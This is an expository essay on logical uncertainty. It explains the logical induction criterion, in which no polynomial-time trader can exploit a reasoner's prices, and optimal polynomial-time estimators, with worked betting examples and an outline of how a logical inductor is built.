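# Inexploitability by polynomial-time traders and optimal polynomial-time estimators

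## Why judge beliefs against efficient competitors rather than the laws of probability?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that follows from what a reasoner already knows but that the reasoner has not yet computed or proved. For example, someone may know how to calculate π but never have calculated its 87,653rd digit. More thinking would resolve this uncertainty, but observing the world would not. To find out how a coin has landed under a cup, however, they would have to look. Probability theory developed around cases like the coin. It gives a reasoner rules for learning from observations, assuming that the reasoner has already drawn every logical consequence of what it knows.

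Researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed two standards for reasoners who don't meet that assumption. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices and ask whether any fast trading program could make unlimited money from them. In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) asks whether any fast algorithm could answer the same questions with noticeably smaller errors. Both standards judge beliefs against competitors with limited computing power. A separate notion, bounded optimality, applies to actions and compares whole agent programs on the same machine.

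### Certainty about every theorem

The difficulty comes from one of the least controversial laws of probability: if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1+1=2. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a reasoner who obeys the law must then be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation. Either way, the reasoner cannot assign φ the 10% probability that seems sensible for a digit nobody has looked up. The argument works for every theorem, however long its shortest proof, and philosophers call the resulting requirement logical omniscience.

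An obvious reply is to weaken the laws, but a weakened law can still be too strong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the axiom about certainty comes in several strengths: a reasoner must be certain of all necessary truths, of all logical truths, or only of the tautologies of propositional logic, which a truth table can establish. The last version allows doubt about the digit in the π example, since no truth table settles it. But a formula with n letters has a truth table of 2ⁿ rows, and nobody knows a method that avoids this kind of growth on all formulas. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) gives a simpler example. A first-year student who has just learned truth tables meets the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, which is a tautology. Surely the student may doubt it at first and grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true.

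A reasoner can easily comply with the weak version by arbitrarily assigning true or false to every propositional letter and then being certain of whatever follows. It breaks no axiom and computes its beliefs quickly, but they are worthless as forecasts. The laws therefore allow this reasoner even though they exclude the careful student.

Famous conjectures can go out of date as examples of logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues opened with the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof on November 20, 2026, found with the company's model Claude, and that the groups behind the proof checker Lean certified it a day later. Digits of π are safer examples because there are always more to compute.

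### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument that beliefs should obey the laws of probability is about betting, and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the bettor's own probabilities, that together guarantee the bettor a loss. In an example from a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent has 51% confidence in a sentence S and 51% in its negation, and so will pay 51 cents for a $1 bet on each. The two bets cost $1.02 and together return exactly $1. The general theorem is that anyone whose probabilities break the axioms is open to a Dutch book. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets at an agent's own odds can guarantee a loss if the agent's probabilities obey the axioms. Defenders of the argument conclude from these two results that rational beliefs obey the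 laws of probability.

The reasoner who gives φ, the claim about the digit of π, a probability of 10% will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. If φ is true, a bookie buys the ticket and the reasoner loses 90 cents. If φ is false, the bookie sells the ticket and the reasoner loses 10 cents. Either loss counts as a sure one, because arithmetic determines the digit, but the bookie has to know the digit to pick the right side. Garrabrant and colleagues start from Ellery Eells's 1990 observation that a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks to run a Dutch book of de Finetti's kind. To be safe from every possible bookie, a reasoner would therefore have to know every logical fact. A bookie who is no better at arithmetic than the reasoner can only guess, and has no reason to expect a profit.

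It is also doubtful that exposure to such a loss shows that the reasoner is at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone with no idea whether a complicated sentence is a logical truth seems more reasonable giving it a probability of 50% than being blindly certain of it, although only certainty would be safe from the loss. Thinking also has a cost. The philosopher Ian Hacking began a 1967 article with a problem from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

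Hacking's remedy, which Pettigrew develops, is to change what counts as a sure loss. A set of bets shows irrationality only if the bettor loses in every world they have not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. These worlds can include logically impossible ones, so the logic student's bets no longer show irrationality.

This removes the excessive demand but leaves very few constraints on belief. Until somebody calculates the digit, worlds where it is a 7 and worlds where it isn't both count as possible, so a probability of 99% passes Hacking's test as easily as 10% does. Garrabrant and colleagues object more generally that a rule suspending the laws until someone proves the relevant implication gives no guidance about what to believe in the meantime. Yet a reasoner who puts 99% on "this digit is a 7" for one digit of π after another is plainly doing something wrong. Anybody who kept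 selling tickets to that reasoner at 99 cents would grow rich without knowing a single digit in advance. The seller needs only a pattern and very little computation. The 2016 proposals replace the bookie with opponents of this kind, who are quick but not omniscient.

### A bet on a licence plate

Kosoy uses a bet to introduce the idea of a good estimate under limited computation. Two friends see a car with the number 7614829 on its plate, and one offers the other a bet at 10:1 that the number is composite. The friend offering the bet will pay ten units if the number is prime and collect one if it is not. Neither has seen the number before or can factor it in their head. The bet is worth taking if the probability that the number is prime exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

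By the prime number theorem, about one number in ln N is prime in the neighbourhood of a large number N. Here ln N is about 15.8, which gives a starting probability of 6.3%. The number is odd, and since half of all numbers are even and (apart from 2) not prime, that doubles the chance. It is not divisible by 3, as two thirds of numbers are not, which multiplies the chance by 3/2. It is not divisible by 5, which contributes a factor of 5/4:

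1/ln(7614829) × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 24%

Kosoy rounds the first factor to 0.06 and gets 22%. The bet is good at either figure, with an expected gain of about one and a half units. It still loses, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099 and so is not prime.

Under the laws of probability, the 24% was an error and the right figure was always zero. If the person goes on to try 7, 11 and 13, none of them divides the number, and each failure raises the estimate, to 33% after all three. Every correct step takes the estimate further from the truth, until the person finds that 271, the fifty-eighth prime, divides the number and the estimate falls to zero. One number is therefore a poor test of a method. Among numbers of this size that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide, about 24% are prime, so someone who can test only those three divisors can do no better than to answer 24% each time. Kosoy's standard averages errors over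 a whole distribution of questions and compares the result with what competitors under the same limits achieve.

The story limits reasoning to mental arithmetic, which is a much tighter limit than the one in the theory. A computer can factor a seven-digit number immediately, and since 2002 mathematicians have had a primality test that is efficient for numbers of any length, so an efficient algorithm need not be uncertain about primality. Efficient algorithms are left uncertain only by harder problems, such as those cryptography relies on.

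### Efficiency, error and regret

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of size n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call such algorithms efficient. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, or 40,000 for numbers of 200 digits. Finding a factor of a 200-digit number by trying every divisor up to its square root can take up to 10¹⁰⁰ divisions, and adding two digits multiplies that limit by ten.

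Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives reasons for equating efficient with polynomial-time. Whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time almost never depends on the details of the machine or how its input is encoded, and an efficient algorithm that calls another efficient algorithm remains efficient. Aaronson grants that a running time of n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ counts as efficient but is hopeless in practice, while 1.00000001ⁿ counts as inefficient but is much faster at any realistic size. He defends the definition on the empirical ground that it has matched practical efficiency often enough for the field to rely on it. Both 2016 proposals have the same problem, since their competitors include algorithms with running time n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

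Squared error, also known as the Brier score, is the penalty (p − y)² for a forecast p, where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. It rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a claim has probability q and reports p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. For a digit of π, with q = 10%, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.09, a report of 0% has 0.10, and a report of 50% has 0.25. Not every penalty behaves like this. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, a report of 0% would cost 0.10 and the honest 10% would cost 0.18, so the forecaster would do best to feign certainty.

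Extra computation also improves the score. For numbers near 7614829 that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, always giving a 24% probability of being prime has an average squared error of about 0.181. A rival who also tries dividing by 7, 11 and 13, and answers zero if any of them divides the number and 33% otherwise, reduces the error to about 0.159.

These comparisons need some tolerance because a competitor can nearly always gain a trivial amount. A function of k is negligible if, for each of 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on, it eventually falls below that inverse power and stays there. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible (it is below 1/k¹⁰ from k = 59 onward), but 1/k¹⁰⁰ is not. This definition suits polynomial time because a negligible quantity multiplied by any polynomial is still negligible, so an efficient algorithm cannot build it into a significant gain by repetition.

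A learner's regret is its total loss over a stated number of rounds minus the total loss of the competitor that did best in hindsight, out of a fixed class. Suppose that each competitor always gives one fixed probability for "this digit of π is a 7", and that 100 digits out of 1,000 turn out to be 7s. The competitor that always answers 10% does best, with a total squared error of 90. A learner with a total squared error of 96 has a regret of 6.

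The logical induction criterion applies to a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner meets the criterion if no trader whose running time is polynomial in the day number n can make unbounded gains by trading at those prices while its possible losses stay bounded.

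An optimal polynomial-time estimator is an efficient algorithm that gives numerical estimates for questions drawn at random from a specified family of distributions. Its average squared error exceeds that of any other efficient algorithm by at most a vanishing amount. In the first version Kosoy states, this amount must be negligible.

A regret bound, the older kind of guarantee, is a theorem that caps a learner's regret after T rounds. In the classic case, the cap holds for every possible sequence of outcomes. If the cap grows more slowly than T, the learner's average disadvantage against the best competitor in the class shrinks toward zero. For example, a cap of √T allows an average disadvantage of 0.1 per round after a hundred rounds and 0.001 after a million.

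## What does it mean that no polynomial-time trader can exploit a reasoner?

Garrabrant and colleagues based their criterion on losses like those of the reasoner who keeps paying 99 cents for tickets on digits of π. To make the criterion exact, they had to define which prices the reasoner posts, what an opponent may do with them, and how much the opponent's tickets are worth before anyone has proved or refuted the sentences on them.

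### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

On each day n the reasoner posts its probability for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, as a price between $0 and $1. The sequence of price lists is called the market. Some program must be able to compute the market, but it can take any amount of time to do so. The prices on any day may break the laws of probability.

A second program, the deductive process, releases finitely many established sentences each day and never withdraws one. In the standard example, by day n it has released every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

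A share of φ pays $1 if φ is true, but on most days the deductive process has settled only a few of the sentences a trader has bet on. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the trader's shares in every world that is still plausible. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. To be plausible on day n, it only has to make every sentence released so far true and follow the usual rules for "not", "and" and "or", so that, for example, exactly one of φ and not-φ is true. Plausible worlds can therefore be mathematically impossible, like the worlds in Hacking's version of the Dutch book argument. Some make both "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is an 8" true until the deductive process releases something that rules this out. The advantage of this definition is that a truth table is enough to check whether a sentence is true in all plausible worlds, whereas no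 program can decide in general what follows from the axioms of arithmetic.

### Bounded losses and unbounded gains

A trader is an algorithm that places an order each day: buy so many shares of one sentence, sell so many of another, all at that day's prices. It may sell shares it does not own, and then owes $1 per share if the sentence is true. After n days, its net value in a world W is

Vₙ(W) = Σ Tᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)),

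where the sum runs over all days i up to n and all sentences φ. Here Tᵢ(φ) is the number of shares of φ that the trader bought on day i (negative if it sold), Pᵢ(φ) is the price it paid, and W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if not.

The trader exploits the market if these net values, taken over every day n and every world that is plausible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor over a given deductive process if no trader that computes its orders in time polynomial in n exploits it. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, expresses the lower bound as a condition that the trader's risk be bounded.

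Suppose "1+1=2" costs 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day 30. On day 29, the sentence is still false in some plausible worlds, where the trader is down $14.50. From day 30 on, it is true in every plausible world and each share has gained 50 cents, so by day 1,000 the trader is up $500. The trader exploits the market because its losses never exceed $14.50 while its gains grow without bound.

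If the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence, the same strategy fails. After 1,000 days the trader has spent $500 on 1,000 shares, which are worth $1,000 in some plausible worlds and nothing in others, so its net value is either +$500 or −$500. After 10,000 days it is either +$5,000 or −$5,000. The set of net values has no upper or lower bound, so this trader does not exploit the market. If unlimited possible gains were enough, a trader that bought the sentence every day and one that sold it every day would both count as exploiting the same price, and every price strictly between 0 and 1 would be exploitable.

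A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", at least one is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least $10.

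### A sentence and its negation at 40 cents

The simplest way to exploit a market is to buy a sentence and its negation when together they cost less than $1. Suppose each costs 40 cents every day. Exactly one of them is true in any plausible world, so the pair is worth $1. A trader that buys one pair a day therefore gains 20 cents a day in every plausible world, and is up $200 after 1,000 days. The trader doesn't need to know what the sentence means. Garrabrant and colleagues count this among the key differences from older methods of pooling expert advice, in which every expert has to forecast the outcomes.

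The natural rule for this trader is to buy one pair whenever a pair costs less than $1. The definition does not allow that rule, because the size of the order jumps from one pair to none as the cost reaches $1, and a trader's orders must depend continuously on the prices. A permitted version makes the order proportional to the mispricing. Let

gₙ = 1 − Pₙ(φ) − Pₙ(not-φ)

be the amount by which the pair is too cheap on day n. The trader buys gₙ pairs, or sells pairs if gₙ is negative, and gains gₙ on each pair, so its profit for the day is gₙ². With both prices at 40 cents, it buys a fifth of a pair and gains 4 cents a day, or $40 in 1,000 days. With both at 60 cents, it sells a fifth of a pair for 24 cents, owes 20 cents, and again gains 4 cents. This trader earns less than the first one, but its total still grows without limit.

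A trader can exploit a market even if the mispricing shrinks toward zero. If gₙ is 1/n, the proportional trader earns 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds $1.65. But a trader that multiplies this order by n buys one whole pair every day and earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which comes to about $7.49 after 1,000 days and $14.39 after a million, and eventually passes any amount. A trader can increase its order this way because the trade carries no risk.

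### Why orders must be continuous

The traders' orders depend on the prices, so a reasoner must take those orders into account when setting prices to avoid losses. If a small change in price can cause an abrupt change in orders, there may be no price that avoids a loss. Some arithmetical sentence χ means "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". Consider a trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more. At a price of 49 cents, χ is true, so the trader gains 51 cents. At 50 cents, χ is false, so the trader keeps the 50 cents it received. The trader gains at least 50 cents per share at every possible price, so if the definition admitted it, no market could satisfy the criterion.

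If a continuous trader switches from buying to selling as the price changes, there is a price in between at which it does neither. For example, it might buy one share of χ at any price up to 49 cents, buy less and less as the price rises from 49 to 50, place no order at 50, and then sell more and more until it sells a whole share at 51. The method for building a logical inductor relies on such prices.

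Formally, an order is a formula that may contain the prices up to that day, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and division by a quantity that is at least 1. This is enough to build ramps like the one in the last example. Since a ramp can be as steep as one likes, requiring orders to be continuous limits traders little. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this requirement to seeing the prices with finite precision. The time limit covers only writing the formula. A trader doesn't have to calculate the prices that go into it, which matters because the reasoner may need far longer than polynomial time to produce them.

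### Why the time limit grows with the day number

A trader limited to n³ steps on day n gets 1,000 steps on day 10 and a billion on day 1,000. Each trader can therefore study more of the market's history as time passes and write longer formulas about it. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomials for convenience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), an abridged account of the theory, says that the choice is not crucial to the definition. Limiting traders to time proportional to n would give a weaker standard, which a reasoner could meet with less computation.

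The choice matters even less than it may seem, because the time limit depends on how one counts days. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* considers someone who looks at a logical inductor only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, with the nth look on day 2^(2ⁿ). Even traders that use exponential time cannot exploit this sparse sequence of prices. Suppose that such a trader takes 2^(n²) steps at the nth look. From the fifth look onward, this is less than the number of the day. The same trader can therefore run in polynomial time in the original market by trading only on the days of the looks. If it exploited the sparse sequence, it would exploit the original market too, which no polynomial-time trader can do.

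### Prices converge

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their results about logical inductors by supposing that the prices lack some good property and describing an efficient trader that would then exploit those prices.

The first result is that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price did not, it would infinitely often fall below one level and infinitely often rise above a higher one, say 40 and 60 cents. A trader could repeatedly buy one share when the price is low and sell it when the price is high. To make the rule continuous, the trader buys part of the share when the price is between 45 and 40 cents and the rest below 40, then sells part between 55 and 60 cents and the rest above 60. It never pays more than 45 cents a share or sells for less than 55, so every full cycle earns at least 10 cents. The trader does not need to predict the swings, because the levels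 are fixed numbers in its program. The criterion covers all efficient traders, including the one with the right numbers.

The trader must also limit its holdings. A trader that bought ten shares and sold them, then bought a hundred and sold them, then a thousand, would profit on every round. But each time it bought, it would have more at stake than before, so its possible losses would be unbounded and it would not exploit the market. The trader in the proof keeps its holdings between zero and one share, so it is never down by more than 45 cents.

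Similar traders force the limiting prices to form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. If the limiting price of a theorem were 95 cents, a trader could wait for the deductive process to release it and then gain about 5 cents a day. If φ and ψ were mutually exclusive and the price of "φ or ψ" settled at something other than the sum of their prices, a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one.

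The limiting price of a sentence that the axioms cannot refute also stays above zero. If the price approached zero, a trader could spend 50 cents on one share when the price reached 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it reached 25, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but it would keep accumulating shares. Since some plausible world always makes the sentence true, its possible gains would be unlimited. This argument counts gains in a single plausible world, whereas the trader that bought a sentence and its negation gained in all of them.

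### Theorems before their proofs

Convergence alone is easy to achieve. A program could price every sentence at zero, search through all proofs, and raise a sentence's price to $1 when it found a proof. Its prices would converge, and its limiting price for every theorem would be right, but it would price each theorem at zero until it found a proof. Logical inductors learn to anticipate the theorems on any list that an efficient program can write out, even if the proofs are extremely long.

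Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs at once. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ can be proved by running the program on input n. Writing φₙ down takes almost no time, but the run may take so long that the deductive process does not release φₙ until day 2ⁿ or much later. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for φₙ on day n still approaches $1 as n grows.

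Suppose instead that the day-n price of φₙ fell below 95 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the deductive process to release the sentence, and then look for the next cheap one. Each purchase gains at least 5 cents and the trader never has more than one unproved share, so it would exploit the market. A long wait for a proof only makes the trader buy less often, because the criterion has no interest rate and no deadline. Checking whether the deductive process has released a sentence may take too long, so the trader in the full proof gives each check a limited number of steps and treats the share as unproved until a check succeeds.

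The result doesn't depend on checking the price of the nth theorem on the nth day. A program that can list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on efficiently can also list every second one, or φ₁, φ₄, φ₉ and so on, so the result applies to those lists too. The price also stays near $1 on all later days.

The same kind of argument applies to relations between sentences whose truth is hard to determine. For each input to the slow program, exactly one of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" is true. Their three prices on day n must add up to nearly $1, even if nobody can yet tell which is true. Similarly, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven on some efficient list are true, the prices in each group must approach a total of $3. As with convergence, these results describe the long run, and a logical inductor may post absurd prices on any finite number of days.

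### Calibration and unpredictable digits

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which they give 80% turn out to be true. Logical inductors have a similar property for any efficiently generated list of sentences, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n is between 70 and 80 cents for infinitely many n. If the share of true sentences among those in this range converges, its limit is between 70% and 80%. If the share doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often. In the formal statement, sentences priced near the edges of the range count only in part.

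Garrabrant and colleagues point out that calibration is easy to fake. A forecaster whose "80%" claims come true too rarely can also assign 80% to some sentences it knows are true. A stronger result holds for sentences selected by any efficient rule, including one that depends continuously on the market's prices. As long as the rule never stops selecting sentences, the average difference between price and truth value keeps returning close to zero, and if it converges, its limit is zero. It is guaranteed to converge when the selected days are far enough apart for a polynomial-time computation to settle each sentence before the next selected day.

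An example shows why the weaker wording is necessary. The first sentence in a list says that one remote digit of π is even, the next ten all say that a second digit is even, the next hundred say the same of a third, and so on. For someone who cannot compute the digits, 50% is the right probability every time. But when each group ends, it makes up about 90% of the list so far, so at least 90% of the list is true after a group of true sentences, and at most about 10% after a group of false ones. The share of true sentences never settles, and a forecaster who sensibly answers 50% looks badly calibrated most of the time.

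When no efficient method can find a pattern in which sentences on a list are true, each sentence's price should match the overall frequency of true sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call a list of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every efficient selection rule, the fraction of selected sentences that are true approaches p. These rules include ones that depend continuously on the market's prices. If a program can efficiently write out such a list, and the axioms prove or disprove each sentence on it, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p.

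Suppose p is 10% but the price is 6 cents infinitely often. A trader can buy at that price, never holding more than one share whose outcome is still open. Its purchases follow an efficient rule, so about 10% of them pay out, and for every 1,000 shares it spends $60 and receives about $100. The definition has to include selection rules that depend on prices because the trader decides when to buy by looking at the price.

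The best-known application is a price of about 10 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7", which holds only if the digit is too remote to compute by the day in question. Standard methods find the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n, so an efficient trader can compute it on day n, and the price that day must approach 0 or $1, whichever is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use much more remote digits in their formal example, at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The positions are 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and the position for n = 4 is far too long to write out. The sentence stays short because it contains only the definition of the function. A logical inductor's price on day n for "this digit is a 7" then approaches 10 cents, provided that the digits are pseudorandom with frequency 10%, which is an assumption of the theorem. Much later,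 once the deductive process settles the digit, the price goes to 0 or $1.

The list with groups of 1, 10 and 100 sentences isn't pseudorandom in this sense, because the fraction of its sentences that are true never converges. A more general theorem covers it by testing it only against selection rules that spread their choices over time, so that the outcome of one group can become known before the next group gets much weight. If the digits pass this test, the price of each new sentence on the list approaches 50 cents.

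### Averages and limits of logical inductors

The average of two logical inductors is not always a logical inductor, and the limiting prices can be worse than the prices that lead to them.

*the set of logical inductors is not convex* answers a question from Sam Eisenstat by showing that the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor. It uses sentences like χ, each of which is true exactly when its price in the first market is below 50 cents. The first market has to price them close to 50 cents, since continuous traders would profit from anything clearly lower or higher. The second market cannot be exploited even by traders with enough time to compute the first market's prices, so it prices the true sentences near $1 and the false ones near zero. In the average of the two markets, true sentences cost about 75 cents and false ones about 25. An efficient trader can buy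 the 75-cent sentences and sell the 25-cent ones, making about 25 cents on each trade. It seems right that the criterion rejects the average, because a trader can tell from its prices which sentences are true, yet those prices are still off by 25 cents.

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post from 2018, shows that a trader can exploit any prices that stay the same from day to day. Take an endless string of binary digits that the axioms leave undetermined. The first ten digits have 1,024 possible values, each described by a sentence, and exactly one of these sentences is true. Their prices must add up to $1 to rule out arbitrage, so at least one costs no more than a tenth of a cent. The trader works through the sentences for the first digit, then the first two, then the first three. Each day it buys $1 worth of shares in the next sentence, and the following day it sells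 them. Since prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and never risks more than $1. When it reaches the cheap sentence about ten digits, it holds at least 1,024 shares, which are worth at least $1,024 in some plausible world. For twenty digits the figure is more than a million dollars. The trader's possible gains have no bound, so it exploits the market.

The limiting prices of a logical inductor are constant prices of this kind. They give every theorem a probability of 1 and obey all the laws of probability, yet a reasoner who posted them from the first day would fail the criterion. No program can compute these prices, so they are not technically a market, but the definition of exploitation applies to any sequence of prices. In a market whose prices move, the same trader might have to sell its shares for less than it paid, and its losses could add up.

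The post concludes that the criterion may be too strong. It distinguishes two things the criterion forbids: a profit in every plausible world, as in the trade at 40 cents, and an unlimited gain in some plausible world at bounded risk, as with the trader that buys an irrefutable sentence as its price falls toward zero. The limiting prices allow only the second, and they assign probability zero to the worlds where it occurs. The post suggests counting gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability, or only if the trader's value in a world grows steadily toward infinity. The trader in the example fails the second test because it is down $1 in the relevant world on most days and far ahead only occasionally. However, a comment on the post sketches a trader that would pass it. This trader buys longer and longer conjunctions, spending 1/2ⁿ of a dollar on the nth at a price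 of at most 1/2ⁿ of a dollar per share. If it finds that the price of a conjunction is too high after all, it sells that conjunction and all the longer ones, gets its money back and tries a different sentence. It never has more than $1 at stake and ends up with at least one share of each conjunction it settles on, so its value grows forever in a world where all of them are true.

Abram Demski, who has also worked on logical uncertainty, replied to the objection in 2021, calling the result puzzling but far from damning. Demski thinks the criterion matters when a method satisfies it for every possible deductive process. Fixed prices can be right for a particular deductive process only if someone tailored them to it beforehand, in which case the reasoner has foreknowledge and learns nothing. Demski also described a weaker criterion that accepts constant prices, and a theorem, proved mostly by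 Eisenstat, that any method satisfying the weaker criterion for every deductive process also satisfies the original one. If the theorem holds, the original criterion's extra strictness excludes no general method of learning. Demski stated the theorem from memory, as unpublished work that might need further technical assumptions. The claim that the original criterion is no stricter than necessary depends on this theorem, unlike the point about foreknowledge.

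## How is such a reasoner built, and how soon do its guarantees hold?

Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that constructs a logical inductor from any deductive process. It combines all efficient traders into one large trader, computes what that trader would order at different prices, and posts prices at which those orders can earn almost nothing. Since the combined trader cannot exploit the market, no individual trader in it can either.

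### Listing the traders

To list all efficient traders, the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs a pair's program for at most the number of steps that the polynomial allows. If the program finishes in time and outputs a valid order, the order counts. Otherwise, the trader does nothing that day. The step limit makes every trader on the list efficient, and every efficient trader is on the list because some polynomial gives it enough steps to finish. The algorithm uses step limits because no program can correctly identify, in every case, which programs run in polynomial time.

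Trader number k joins on day k, so the algorithm handles only n traders on day n. Starting late doesn't affect whether a trader exploits the market, because missing the first k − 1 days changes its total gains or losses by only a fixed amount.

### Capping each trader's losses

If the algorithm just added up all the orders, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. It therefore gives each trader a budget of b dollars. Each day, the algorithm shrinks a trader's new order if, in any plausible world, the order could lose more than what remains of the trader's budget in that world.

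Suppose a trader with a $5 budget is down $3 in some plausible world and places an order that could lose another $4 there. It has $2 left, so the algorithm halves the order. The algorithm also tracks what the trader's original orders would have lost. Here that is $7, which is over the budget, so the algorithm ignores the trader's orders from the next day on.

These checks are slow but always finish, because only the sentences the trader has bought or sold matter, and there are finitely many ways to make them true or false. The amount of shrinking depends continuously on the day's prices, so the smaller order still satisfies the rules for traders.

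One trader may exploit a market without ever being more than $1 down, while another is at some point $500 down, and the algorithm cannot determine in advance how large a budget each trader needs. It therefore runs infinitely many copies of each trader, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. If a trader's losses always stay below b dollars, the copy with a budget of b dollars places the same orders as the original.

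### Adding the traders together

The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has a prior weight of 2^(−k−b). The algorithm multiplies the copy's orders by this weight and then adds up the orders of all copies. The most that the combined trader can lose is

Σ 2^(−k−b) × b = $2,

where the sum runs over all traders k and all budgets b.

Suppose that trader 10 exploits the market and its losses always stay below $3. Its copy with a $3 budget has a weight of 2⁻¹³, or 1/8,192. When the trader has gained $1 million, this copy contributes about $122 to the combined trader, and all the other copies together cannot lose more than $2. The combined trader's gains therefore grow without bound as trader 10's do, so it exploits the market too. The same argument applies to any efficient trader that exploits the market.

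The algorithm can add up the orders from infinitely many copies because all copies whose budgets exceed anything the trader could have lost so far place identical orders. The weights of these copies form a geometric series with a known sum.

A trader loses influence only when its copies run out of money. Half of its weight is on the $1 copy, a quarter on the $2 copy, an eighth on the $3 copy, and so on. Once a trader has been $3 down in some plausible world, those three copies stop trading and it keeps an eighth of its original weight. The copies do not resume trading if the trader later recovers.

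### Finding prices that leave no profit

Consider a single sentence on day 2, when only the first two traders have joined. Counting all its copies, trader 1 has a weight of 0.5 and trader 2 has a weight of 0.25. Suppose that at price p trader 1 wants 0.9 − p shares and trader 2 wants 0.2 − p, where a negative number means selling, and that neither is near a budget limit. Their combined demand is

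0.5 × (0.9 − p) + 0.25 × (0.2 − p) = 0.5 − 0.75p,

which is zero at p = 2/3. At that price, trader 1 buys about 0.117 shares (after weighting) and trader 2 sells the same number. The combined trader holds nothing and cannot gain or lose, whether or not the sentence is true.

The price of 67 cents is a weighted average of 90 cents, where trader 1 would stop buying, and 20 cents, where trader 2 would stop selling. If the sentence is true, trader 1 gains about 4 cents at trader 2's expense. If trader 2 lost a total of $3 on such bets, its weight would fall to 1/32. With the same two demands and no other traders, the price would then be about 86 cents.

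Sometimes no price makes demand zero. If the combined trader would buy at every price, the algorithm sets the price to $1, and a share bought at $1 can never make a profit. If it would sell at every price, the algorithm sets the price to $0, so the seller receives nothing.

With several sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of the others, so the algorithm has to find all the prices together. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The cube can have any number of dimensions. Here it has one for each sentence that the combined trader might trade that day, so each point in it is a list of prices. The map changes each price according to the rule

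new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares demanded at the old prices)).

Adding a number of shares to a price is odd, as they acknowledge, but it gives the right result. At a fixed point, the rule leaves every price unchanged, so for each sentence the combined trader orders nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0. It cannot gain from any of these in any world.

The theorem proves that such prices exist but gives no method for finding them, and they may not be fractions that a program can write down exactly. The algorithm therefore tries one list of fractions after another until it finds one at which the combined trader's order for day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Since orders are continuous, any list close enough to the fixed point passes this test, so the search always ends. The combined trader can gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and so on, for a total of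 less than $1. It therefore does not exploit the market, which implies that no efficient trader does either.

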